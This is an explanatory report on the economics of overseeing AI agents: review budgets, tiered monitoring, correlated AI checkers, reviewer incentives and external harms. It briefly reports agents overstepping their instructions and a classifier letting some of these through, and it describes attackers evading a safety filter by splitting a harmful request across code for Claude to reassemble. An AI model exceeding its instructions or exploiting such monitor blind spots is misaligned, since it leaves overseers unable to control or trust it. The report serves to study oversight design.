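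| Share unreviewed | Review cost per action | Expected harm per action | Total | Cost of leaving one more action unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| 25% | $1.50 | $0.28 | $1.78 | $1.40 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.70 | $1.70 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $1.28 | $1.78 | $2.60 |
| 100% | $0.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.20 |

Reviewing half the actions costs $1.70 per action, compared with $2.00 for reviewing all or none of them. At one half, leaving one more action unreviewed would add $2 in losses, the same amount as its review costs. In general, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), if this is between 0 and 1.

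If errors do not spread, β is zero and the total becomes c − (c − h)a. This is a straight line in a, so the cheapest choice is to review nothing if h is below c and everything if h is above it. With β at 1.5 and reviews at $2, partial review is best when h is between $0.50 and $2. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed falls from 78% when h is $0.60 to 8% when h is $1.60.

Partial review can work because a single check may end a run of errors. If the manufacturer had checked one order in ten at random, and its reviewer had noticed the price and removed the cause, it would have placed about ten bad orders on average instead of forty.

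Darapaneni and colleagues offer the formula as a conceptual model, not an estimate, and say that nobody has measured h or β in a real deployment. The formula assumes that reviews catch every error and that all the actions are alike. A firm can use it to justify reviewing some of its agent's work, but not to decide what percentage to review. The researchers recommend setting a separate percentage for each class of action, and reviewing every action for which the law requires a human decision, whatever the cost.

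### Estimating oversight costs from workflow records

A firm that has not yet installed an agent may already have records of how its staff do the work. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses such records to estimate how often an agent would need help. It sorts the work into situations, defined by the latest step, the type of item, its value, and whether a person or a computer system took the step. The agent hands a decision to a person if the situation is rare in the records, if a lot of money is involved, or if staff have responded to it in too many different ways.

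The expected cost of handling a case is then

c_A × (all steps) + (c_H − c_A) × (steps handed to a person)

where c_A is the cost of a step the agent takes alone and c_H is the cost of one that a person handles. Pal and Bhattacharya also give a version that adds a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone.

They applied the method to a multinational company's purchasing records, which follow 251,734 cases from order to payment. They measured how much staff responses varied in bits, where 2 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely steps. If an agent acted alone only on steps within a 2-bit limit, it could take 72.2% of steps but finish only 49.6% of cases without help, because a single step over the limit requires a person. With a 1.5-bit limit, it could take 53.3% of steps alone but finish only 7.1% of cases. A firm whose agent handles most steps may therefore still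 need staff on nearly every purchase.

Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent always took the step that staff had most often taken in that situation, and a step counted as correct if it matched what staff had done next.

| Limit on variety | Steps handed to a person, per case | Cases with no unreviewed mistake |
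|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The study counts human interventions but does not assign them a cost. If each one costs an extra $2, moving from 1.5 to 2 bits saves $1.52 per case but spoils six more cases per hundred, so it is worthwhile only if a spoiled case costs less than about $25. Going from 2 to 2.25 bits saves another $0.72 per case but spoils 4.4 more per hundred, so it is worthwhile only if a spoiled case costs less than about $16.

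These success rates are a poor guide to modern agents, which can do more than copy the most common step. A step that differs from the historical one may also be harmless. The method is more useful for finding bottlenecks. In the test, just 33 situations, most of them involving creating orders and recording goods and invoices, accounted for 13.4% of decisions but came up in 69.1% of cases. Better controls at those points would free far more cases from human handling than the same effort spread evenly.

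### Concentrating a fixed review budget

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) works out where a limited amount of review does the most good. The first step is to check whether the budget can meet the firm's quality target. If an agent is right a share s of the time and reviewers catch a share q of its errors, the firm must review a fraction (M − s)/((1 − s)q) of the output to reach a target M. For example, if the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the target is 80%, the firm must review about 85% of the output. Reviewing everything would raise quality to only about 84%, so to reach a 90% target the firm would need a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

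When the target is feasible, Azevedo's formula allocates supervised work in proportion to s√(s(1 − s)), which is highest where the agent succeeds about 75% of the time. Reviewers find few errors in tasks that the agent nearly always gets right. Where it usually fails, most of the output needs redoing, so the firm should delegate less of that work. The threshold rule takes the agent's tasks as given and favours checking the ones it does worst, if errors in each would do the same damage. A firm can use both, first withdrawing the tasks that its agent does badly and then using expected loss to decide which of the rest to check. It needs the threshold rule in any case, because Azevedo's formula treats all errors as equally harmful.

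The evidence for the method is weak. In a simulation, sending work to the right reviewer and giving some items priority raised the success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Azevedo built the simulation on the same assumptions as the theory and did not compare the method with strong alternatives. Azevedo also attributes the gain partly to reviewing the most uncertain items first, but the paper's priority weight, 1/(s(1 − s)), is lowest for those items. The result therefore cannot show that firms should send reviewers to the most uncertain work.

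Azevedo also analysed a partly reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, in which a reviewer's output feeds three separate checks before a final decision. The analysis favours improving the reviewer over adding effort at the final decision, because an error the reviewer misses can cause all three checks to go wrong. Nobody tested the change in a working business.

### A cheap check on everything

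Tiered monitoring applies a cheap check to every action and an expensive one only to the actions that the cheap check flags, so a firm does not have to know in advance which actions are risky. Suppose software screens the purchasing agent's reorders for one cent each and flags 5% of them, including 90% of those with errors. A reviewer then checks each flagged order for $2 and catches 85% of the remaining errors among them. Together, the two checks cost an average of $0.11 per order and catch 76.5% of all errors, which prevents an average loss of $1.15 per order. Checking reorders is therefore well worth the cost, although it was not at $2 per order.

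Some actions, such as deletions, are dangerous enough to send straight to a reviewer every time. Tiered monitoring would cost $1.89 less per deletion, but it would let through another $4.25 of expected loss.

The best-documented savings come from filters against misuse. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes software that blocks attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude, such as help with making chemical weapons. The first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Its replacement adds about 1%. A small detector checks all traffic at almost no extra cost because it uses signals Claude already produces while composing an answer. A more powerful classifier then examines only the exchanges the detector flags, which are about 5.5% of the total according to United Nations University's *From catching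 bad words to understanding bad intent*. The new version also refuses fewer harmless requests (0.05%), and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 hostile attempts.

Those figures describe a filter for conversations about a few dangerous subjects, which is an easier job than judging whether an agent should delete a file. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite the drop in cost as a model for businesses. They argue that firms now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets and should choose based on risk instead. They also note costs beyond the classifier, such as storing records of everything an agent does and paying experts to judge the alerts.

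Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a real agent that writes software. Actions that only read files go unchecked, as do edits within the project, which the programmer can reverse. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands. It first makes a quick decision, erring towards blocking, then reasons at length about any action it flagged.

The second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

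Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed action does. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and each false alarm wastes $1 of somebody's time. Ignoring computing costs, the second look is then worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less than about $7,800 of damage on average. Above that, the firm should keep the first verdict and accept the false alarms.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later test in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

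### When AI checkers share blind spots

A second AI checker is worth less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. AI checks are cheap, so a firm may want to buy several. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of errors would get past both. With a correlation of 0.25 between their mistakes, 8% would. The second checker then stops 12 errors in every hundred instead of 16. It is worth a quarter less than a firm that assumed independence would expect, and the remaining loss is twice as large.

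*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula from earlier work by Kohli to convert k checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the checkers' errors. At φ = 0.25, three checkers are equivalent to two independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the equivalent above four. But this average can understate the value of a checker that uses a different kind of evidence, which may help on a few decisions where the others fail.

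A correlation of 0.25 between checkers' errors is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that correlation between models judging the same factual claims, and 0.28 between detectors that read the models' internal signals. The detectors, which are the kind of cheap first check that Anthropic uses, agreed on a wrong answer less often than the models did, but only because they were more accurate. Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation but did not eliminate shared errors. When two checkers make the same mistake, the firm sees no disagreement that would alert it.

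*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports such a case. Two leading models approved all 40 parts of a test set. A very simple statistical check then exposed a bias that both had missed, and correcting it overturned three of the study's main findings.

The same problem arises between a checker and the agent it checks. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a program and another approves it. For high-risk changes, Bhati proposes combining different kinds of evidence, such as automated security scans, tests written by people and a limited trial release. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) similarly warns that if 21 agents choose portfolios using the same underlying model, an apparently diversified fund may amount to one large bet. It suggests using models from several developers alongside conventional software.

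Combining different kinds of AI review seems to help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different kinds of review together found 56.7% of known errors, while two reviews of the same kind found 42.7%. But this comparison was made after the fact with one of the better-performing combinations, so the usual gain may be smaller. For the threshold rule, a firm should estimate q using the agent's own past mistakes where it can, rather than planted errors alone.

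### Harms that an efficient budget still misses

The threshold rule depends on estimates of how often an agent fails, and for rare failures those estimates are nearly useless. If an agent has made 1,000 deletions without a serious mistake, the true chance of one on each deletion could still be as high as about 0.3%. If a mistake costs $50,000, checking a deletion could be worth anything from almost nothing to about $127. Even a large dataset may contain few examples of a particular choice. The purchasing data that Pal and Bhattacharya studied contain 1.6 million events, yet about one step in eight was a choice that the company had made fewer than 1,000 times in that situation.

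A harm that takes months to appear also distorts the estimates, because the firm counts only the errors it has noticed. Review can hide a gradual decline in the agent's performance, an effect Azevedo calls masking. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. If the agent's success rate then falls to 50%, 85% of the finished work is still right, so a manager who watches only the finished work sees a small dip. Azevedo recommends recording quality before and after correction. In the simulations, rules based only on corrected work gave the agent 36% too much authority.

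Other harms consist of steps that each look harmless. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if every handover between agents loses 3% of what the user wanted, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. Attackers have exploited the same weakness to get past Anthropic's earlier filters, by scattering a harmful request through computer code and asking Claude to reassemble it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each question and answer together. This more than halved successful attacks but used 50% more computing power, until the lightweight first check reduced the amount needed.

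Checks on totals can catch some harms that checks on single actions miss. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, stops and asks the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but it cannot count actions that it never flagged. Each of the forty orders, if placed at the 50,000-rupee limit, would have overcharged the manufacturer by about 8,300 rupees, perhaps too little to justify a check. Together, the overcharges would have totaled about 333,000 rupees. A weekly comparison of prices paid with market prices would have exposed the pattern cheaply if somebody had thought to set one up.

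## Why human checking gets more expensive as agents improve

The threshold rule assumes that a firm paying $2 for a check gets one, but a reviewer can approve an action without reading it, and the firm usually cannot tell. If the agent is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves without reading will nearly always be right too. As agents improve, reviewers therefore gain less by reading carefully, and the firm may have to pay them more to do it.

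### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains how the paradox can make it rational for a firm to delay adopting an AI system, run it unchecked, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, even when a person and the AI would do the best work together.

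A simple version of the argument needs three quantities. Checking an action properly costs the reviewer e in time and concentration, the agent errs with probability p, and a careful reviewer catches an error with probability q. The firm cannot see effort, so it pays a bonus b whenever the finished action turns out to be free of errors. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns the bonus with probability 1 − p. A careful reviewer earns it with probability 1 − p + pq. Care therefore adds bpq to the reviewer's expected pay, and it is worth the effort only if

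b ≥ e/(pq)

With e = $1 and q = 0.8, the figures are:

| Agent's error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Damage per error that would justify paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $619 |
| 1% | $125 | $15,594 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1.56 million |

If the firm could see the reviewer's effort, it would pay only the $1 that a check costs them. Checking would then be worthwhile once an error did $25 of damage at a 5% error rate, or $1,250 at 0.1%. The bonus raises those thresholds so much because the firm pays most of it for actions the agent would have gotten right without review. At a 0.1% error rate, the agent gets 9,990 of every 10,000 actions right, and the firm pays $1,250 for each of them.

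Checking is also expensive partly because the firm can't charge the reviewer for mistakes. A fine of $1,250 for each missed error would create the same incentive as the bonus. A careful reviewer would miss one error in 5,000 actions, so the expected fine would be 25 cents an action, and a wage of $1.25 an action would cover both the fine and the effort. But few employees could afford to lose 1,000 actions' pay over one missed error. The threat of losing a well-paid job creates a similar incentive, but only up to the value of the job.

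Even diligent, well-informed reviewers may stop checking an AI's work as its error rate falls. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the reward for a correct result against the effort of verifying it. In the paper's illustrative settings, the employer has nearly twice as much at stake in each result as the worker. For a worker with a verification ability of 1 and an efficiency of 0.5 on the paper's scales, the formulas imply that checking stops once the AI's error rate falls to about 6%, while the employer would want it to continue until the rate reached about 0.8%. Huang and colleagues also prove that a tiny difference in skill can switch a worker from doing a job by hand to delegating it unchecked, so an employer may get little warning.

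### How the method of payment changes the result

The firm's costs don't have to grow if it pays only for errors caught. A careful reviewer catches an error in a fraction pq of actions, so the reward for each catch must again be at least e/(pq), or $1,250 at an error rate of 0.1%. But the firm now pays it only once in 1,250 actions on average, so its expected cost stays at $1 an action however rare errors become.

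For this to work, the firm must be able to confirm that flagged errors are real, or reviewers will earn as much from false alarms as from true ones. Reviewers' income also becomes erratic. Someone who checks 250 actions a day would catch one error per working week on average, and would probably want extra pay for the uncertainty. Even with this scheme, checking for errors that do less than $1,250 of damage still fails the threshold rule.

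Many ordinary incentive schemes reward correct results instead. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study all schemes in which pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct. These include random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, so a firm cannot avoid the problem just by auditing a sample. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results and the reviewer is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. They also prove that pay must grow without limit under more elaborate rules, but the minimum they establish for a risk-neutral reviewer rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p rises 50-fold but its logarithm rises only 2.3-fold, so more elaborate rules could cost much less than the proportional bonus.

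One such rule pays the reviewer only when a whole batch proves free of errors. Suppose the firm pays $2,220 for each clean batch of 1,000 actions, and the agent errs 0.1% of the time. A careful reviewer delivers a clean batch 82% of the time, and one who approves everything does so 37% of the time. Careful review therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by about $1,001, just enough to justify $1,000 of effort. The firm's expected cost is $1.82 an action, compared with almost $1,250 under the simple bonus. Yin and colleagues hold the number of tasks fixed as errors become rarer, whereas this firm would enlarge its batches, to 10,000 actions at an error rate of 0.01%. The rule fails if errors take years to surface. A reviewer who learns that an error slipped through early in a batch also has no reason to check the rest.

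Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of the actions a reviewer sees contain planted errors, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of them, a bonus of $25 is enough. The firm then pays an average of about $1 in bonuses per action reviewed, plus the cost of preparing the planted errors. Neither amount depends on how often the agent itself errs. A firm that already plants unsafe actions to measure its reviewers, as Srivastava recommends, could pay bonuses for catching those same actions.

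Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes look more natural, but a reliable agent produces few of them. If the agent takes actions, such as making payments, the firm must also stop a planted payment from going through if the reviewer approves it.

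The scheme has been tested only in simulations so far. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives to estimate an average from a political survey to a given precision, and about 70% less in a study of proteins. But the simulations used a formula to set the reviewers' effort, so these are the savings the firm would get if people responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes.

### How people respond to bonuses and reliable AI

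*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each one they saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

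| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed how people behaved but had little effect on accuracy. Some participants said they chose to solve images on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. The targeted bonus helped most where people were better than the AI, raising accuracy there from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also slowed people down, so they got roughly 15 images right on average, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus.

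The experiment differed greatly from supervising an agent. The researchers chose a third of the images because people did better on them than the AI, so participants often saw AI errors. Participants also earned the bonus for redoing the work rather than for catching mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that a bonus for visible effort can produce the appearance of effort, and that aiming the bonus at doubtful cases works better.

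*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people rating material with AI help, tested a larger reward, a bonus equal to hourly pay for raters who reached 80% accuracy over at least six ratings. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the AI, though it seemed to help on harder examples. Paying more for results therefore may not improve checking, even when errors are fairly common.

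There is also some evidence that better AI makes people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability. Those with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Recruiters doing professional work resemble a firm's reviewers more closely than online volunteers do. But the recruiters were using advice to make their own judgements, whereas a reviewer of agents often sees only a finished action and a button to approve it.

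Rare errors may be harder to notice as well as less rewarding to look for. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the flow of AI output to human reviewers, cites research in which inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. If the catch rate q falls along with the error rate p, the bonus has to rise even faster. At an error rate of 0.1%, it rises from $1,250 to $2,000 if reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of 80%. Supervising agents could be harder than inspection, because an inspector usually knows what the target looks like, while an agent may make a kind of mistake the reviewer has never seen. Planted errors might help here too, because reviewers would see errors more often.

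Studies of agents suggest that an 80% catch rate is optimistic. At the 13.6% catch rate of the human testers in Anthropic's Claude Code test, the bonus would be about $7,350. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked records of an agent's work. With the usual display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A firm that judged the new display by speed or confidence would have overrated it.

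### What a careful check involves

The $1 of effort per check in the examples above is too low for much of what agents do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a field study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer paid $40 an hour would take about half an hour to read it. That is $20 of effort, and at that rate every dollar figure in the first table would be 20 times higher.

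Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether coding agents could do its routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted range, and the scientists discovered only by examining its steps that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average. A reviewer paid a bonus for correct results would have earned it by approving this work, even though the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another fly.

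The laboratory also found some quick checks. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a person can see at a glance from a plot of their positions whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But if the agent confuses two programming languages that number frames differently, every label shifts by one frame and the plot still looks plausible.

These scientists probably make human oversight look more effective than it would be with paid supervisors, because they had expert knowledge, were looking for failures, and examined the agents' work afterwards instead of approving it under time pressure. Passi and Singh did not measure how many errors the scientists caught. The study is good evidence of how much work a proper check requires, but not of how often an employee would skip it. Passi and Singh recommend that firms give overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, all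 of which cost money that a budget for "a human in the loop" may leave out.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that prolonged use of automation weakens people's judgement and that repeated approval requests lead them to stop reading. They recommend rotating reviewers and setting aside practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

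h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much skill a person gains from a failure, and γ is how much skill they lose with each case left to the AI. If a person gains as much skill from one failure as they lose over ten cases left to the AI, they must work 67% of cases when the AI fails 5% of the time and 99% when it fails 0.1% of the time. These figures are so extreme because of the assumption that people learn only from failures. If people also learn from cases the AI gets right, they need less practice, but the required share still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from those cases as from failures.

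### When verification costs more than it is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from one firm's reviewers to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. Their model gives each task two costs:

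- The cost to automate is i/K, where i ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by difficulty and K is computing power combined with reusable knowledge. A firm automates a task when this cost is below the human wage, w.
- The cost to verify is w·t/S, where t is the time before the result shows whether the work was right and S is the reviewer's experience. A firm verifies a task when this cost is below its verification budget, B, the most it is willing to pay for the check.

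The verifiable share consists of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can affordably verify. Catalini and colleagues use "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They also define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. This gap can understate the danger. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 50%, but only 30% meet both conditions, the gap is 10% while the runaway risk zone contains 30% of all tasks.

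Doubling K halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. Automation may even make verification more expensive, because reviewers gain experience by doing the work. If agents take over the junior jobs, fewer people will become capable of checking the agents' work. In a steady state of the model, halving the time people spend practising halves S. A check that cost $200 then costs $400, and a firm with a budget of $300 stops buying it.

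Skipping such a check is rational for the firm if the check would cost more than it would save the firm. The firm underinvests only if the check would also prevent enough harm to outsiders to justify its cost. The runaway risk zone can contain tasks that meet this condition and tasks that don't, so its size alone does not measure underinvestment.

### Can firms automate verification cheaply?

The argument assumes that verification stays expensive, and part of that assumption is true only by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only if nobody has reduced it to a measurement. Once a firm can replace the reviewer with an automatic software test, they reclassify the check as ordinary automated work. Human verification therefore remains scarce in their model no matter how many checks machines take over. The formula also multiplies the whole waiting time t by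 a wage, although waiting a year for a result does not take a year of anyone's labour. They justify this by saying that the reviewer remains responsible for the outcome throughout, but that makes t partly a measure of risk.

AI can do some checking well. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written briefs about companies' accounts. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. In tests of 25 defective drafts at each number of lookups, it caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check of nine lookups was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. If a lookup took three seconds, the threshold would fall to 0.075%. Quick automated checks can therefore remain worthwhile for agents far more reliable than those worth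 having a person review.

This test had accounts to look up, but many business decisions have no comparable record. For those decisions, Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. AI checkers share blind spots, which supports that warning, though a second checker still catches some errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* objects that if a person is accountable for the result, somebody must verify the AI verifier, and the chain ends with a human reviewer whose time is limited. But under tiered monitoring the last reviewer doesn't have to see everything, so human time limits only how much suspicious or unfamiliar work the firm can handle. That is a looser limit than the one Catalini and colleagues describe. *Flow-by-Flow* is right that higher volume can still outweigh better accuracy. If an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it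 approves 50% more harmful ones.

The assumption therefore fits work whose results take years to judge, such as strategy and investment, but fits poorly where software can check an agent's output against a reliable record, as with invoices or account balances.

### The firm's options

Suppose a firm could replace an agent that errs in 5% of actions with one that errs in 2%. Each error costs the firm $4,000, and a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors.

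| Choice | Expected pay per action | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent, bonus for correct results | $24.75 | $40.00 | $64.75 |
| Better agent, no check | $0 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| Better agent, bonus for correct results | $62.25 | $16.00 | $78.25 |
| Better agent, bonus for planted errors (5% of actions) | $1.05 | $16.00 | $17.05 |

Paying more for correct results makes sense only when errors are very costly. In this example, it makes the better agent the cheapest choice among the first three rows once an error costs more than $6,250. Before raising the bonus, a firm should check whether it can pay for planted errors, confirmed catches or clean batches instead. The planted-error figure excludes the cost of preparing the errors, but the scheme would keep its advantage over the weaker agent unless that cost exceeded $47 an action.

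Checking less makes sense when even a diligent check would cost more than the loss it prevents. If a check costs $1, then at the 2% error rate this applies to errors that cost less than about $63. Checking less can also make sense where people add nothing to a capable system. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and others. An AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who used it did no better on average than those who did not. Moehring suggests automating the cases where the AI is confident and sending people the harder ones. The firm should then remove the nominal reviewer from the automated cases, so that it doesn't pay for approvals that provide no protection.

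Redesigning the task is worthwhile if it costs less than the attention it saves. It saves the most when errors are predictable. Suppose an agent errs in 0.1% of actions, but nearly all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of those actions. The error rate in that tenth is 1%. If people check only that tenth, the bonus for correct results falls from $1,250 to $125 and the firm pays it on a tenth as many actions, so the total bill falls by about 99%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review they need as well as how accurate they are.

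Telling reviewers how often the agent errs is another inexpensive change. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that, in its model, a more capable AI always improves joint performance if workers judge its ability correctly. If workers overrate the AI, they cut their effort too far, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI makes joint performance worse. Accurate information corrects that mistake, but it will not motivate a reviewer who correctly concludes that checking is not worth the effort.

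Choosing a less capable agent is rational only within a narrow range of error costs. In the example, the weaker agent is the cheapest of the first three choices when an error costs between $2,475 and $6,250. Below that range, the firm should run the better agent unchecked, and above it, pay the larger bonus. The range disappears if the better agent's error rate is below 1%, because it then makes fewer errors unchecked than the weaker agent does with a careful reviewer. It also disappears if the firm can pay for planted errors at the cost shown, because the better agent with a reviewer is then cheaper no matter how much damage an error does.

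## Harm that falls on people outside the firm

The examples of checking and reviewing counted only what an error costs the firm. When an agent's mistakes also hurt customers or strangers, a firm can calculate its own costs correctly and still spend too little for society as a whole, as the wholesaler did when it bought a filter instead of hiring a clerk. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) makes the same argument about computer security and calls the result rational underinvestment. It adds that damage can spread from a cyberattack's first victim to the firms that do business with that victim.

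### Adding outsiders' losses to the model

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the Gordon–Loeb model to count these losses. They kept the failure function and replaced the private loss L with the total loss. If γ is the external loss divided by the private loss, the total is (1 + γ)L. The best budget for everyone together is the one at which the last dollar saves one dollar of total expected loss:

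−S_z(z, v)·(1 + γ)L = 1

The 37% limit then applies to the total expected loss, again assuming log-convexity. As a share of the firm's own expected loss, the limit is (1 + γ)/e, where γ is the ratio of external to private loss. This share is about 74% when the two losses are equal, and it exceeds 100% when the external loss is more than about 1.7 times the private loss. Above that ratio, the best budget for everyone can exceed the firm's own expected loss, and no profit-seeking firm would choose such a budget unaided.

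In their numerical example, a firm that considers only its own losses spends $60,000. If external and private losses are equal, it should spend $126,274, so it falls 52% short. These figures fit the power family with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and an expected private loss of $256,000. The same function gives the other rows of this table:

| External loss ÷ private loss | Best budget for everyone | Shortfall if the firm spends $60,000 |
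|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $95,959 | 37% |
| 1 | $126,274 | 52% |
| 2 | $177,128 | 66% |
| 4 | $257,771 | 77% |

In the last row, the best budget is slightly more than the firm's whole expected private loss.

The 37% ceiling applies to the total budget, so counting outsiders' losses can justify a budget increase of much more than 37% of those losses. A firm with the failure function from the worked example and an expected private loss of $144,300 spends nothing on oversight, because the first dollar would save it exactly one dollar. If outsiders also expect to lose $14,400, the best budget for the combined loss is about $13,750, or 95% of the outsiders' loss.

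Without oversight, the firm in the worked example has a 12% chance of a failure that would cost it $5 million, and the best oversight budget for the firm alone is $205,600. If the same failure would also do $20 million of damage to outsiders, the total loss is $25 million, and the best budget for the firm and outsiders combined is about $437,800. Raising the budget to that level cuts the chance of failure from 2.9% to 0.58%. On average, it would leave the firm $116,800 a year worse off and outsiders $461,700 better off, a net gain of $344,900.

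Under this function, the firm's shortfall is ln(1 + γ)/k, so it grows with the logarithm of total loss divided by private loss. The harm left to outsiders grows much faster, in proportion to γ. The firm stops spending when its own remaining expected loss is 1/k, or $144,300, and outsiders' expected loss is then γ times as large.

| External loss from a failure | Best budget for everyone | Firm's shortfall | Outsiders' expected yearly loss if the firm spends $205,600 |
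|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $305,600 | $100,000 | $144,300 |
| $20 million | $437,800 | $232,200 | $577,100 |
| $75 million | $605,600 | $400,000 | $2,164,000 |
| $315 million | $805,600 | $600,000 | $9,089,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the external loss grows 63-fold, but the shortfall in oversight spending grows only sixfold. A regulator who judged the problem by the size of the shortfall would badly underestimate it. The missing oversight would also cost little compared with the harm it would prevent. These results depend on the exponential family, in which the best budget grows with the logarithm of the total loss. In the power family with β = 1, the best budget grows roughly with the square root of the total loss, so large external losses call for much more spending.

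A firm with little at stake may buy no oversight. With these figures, that happens when a failure would cost the firm less than about $1.2 million, no matter how much it would cost others.

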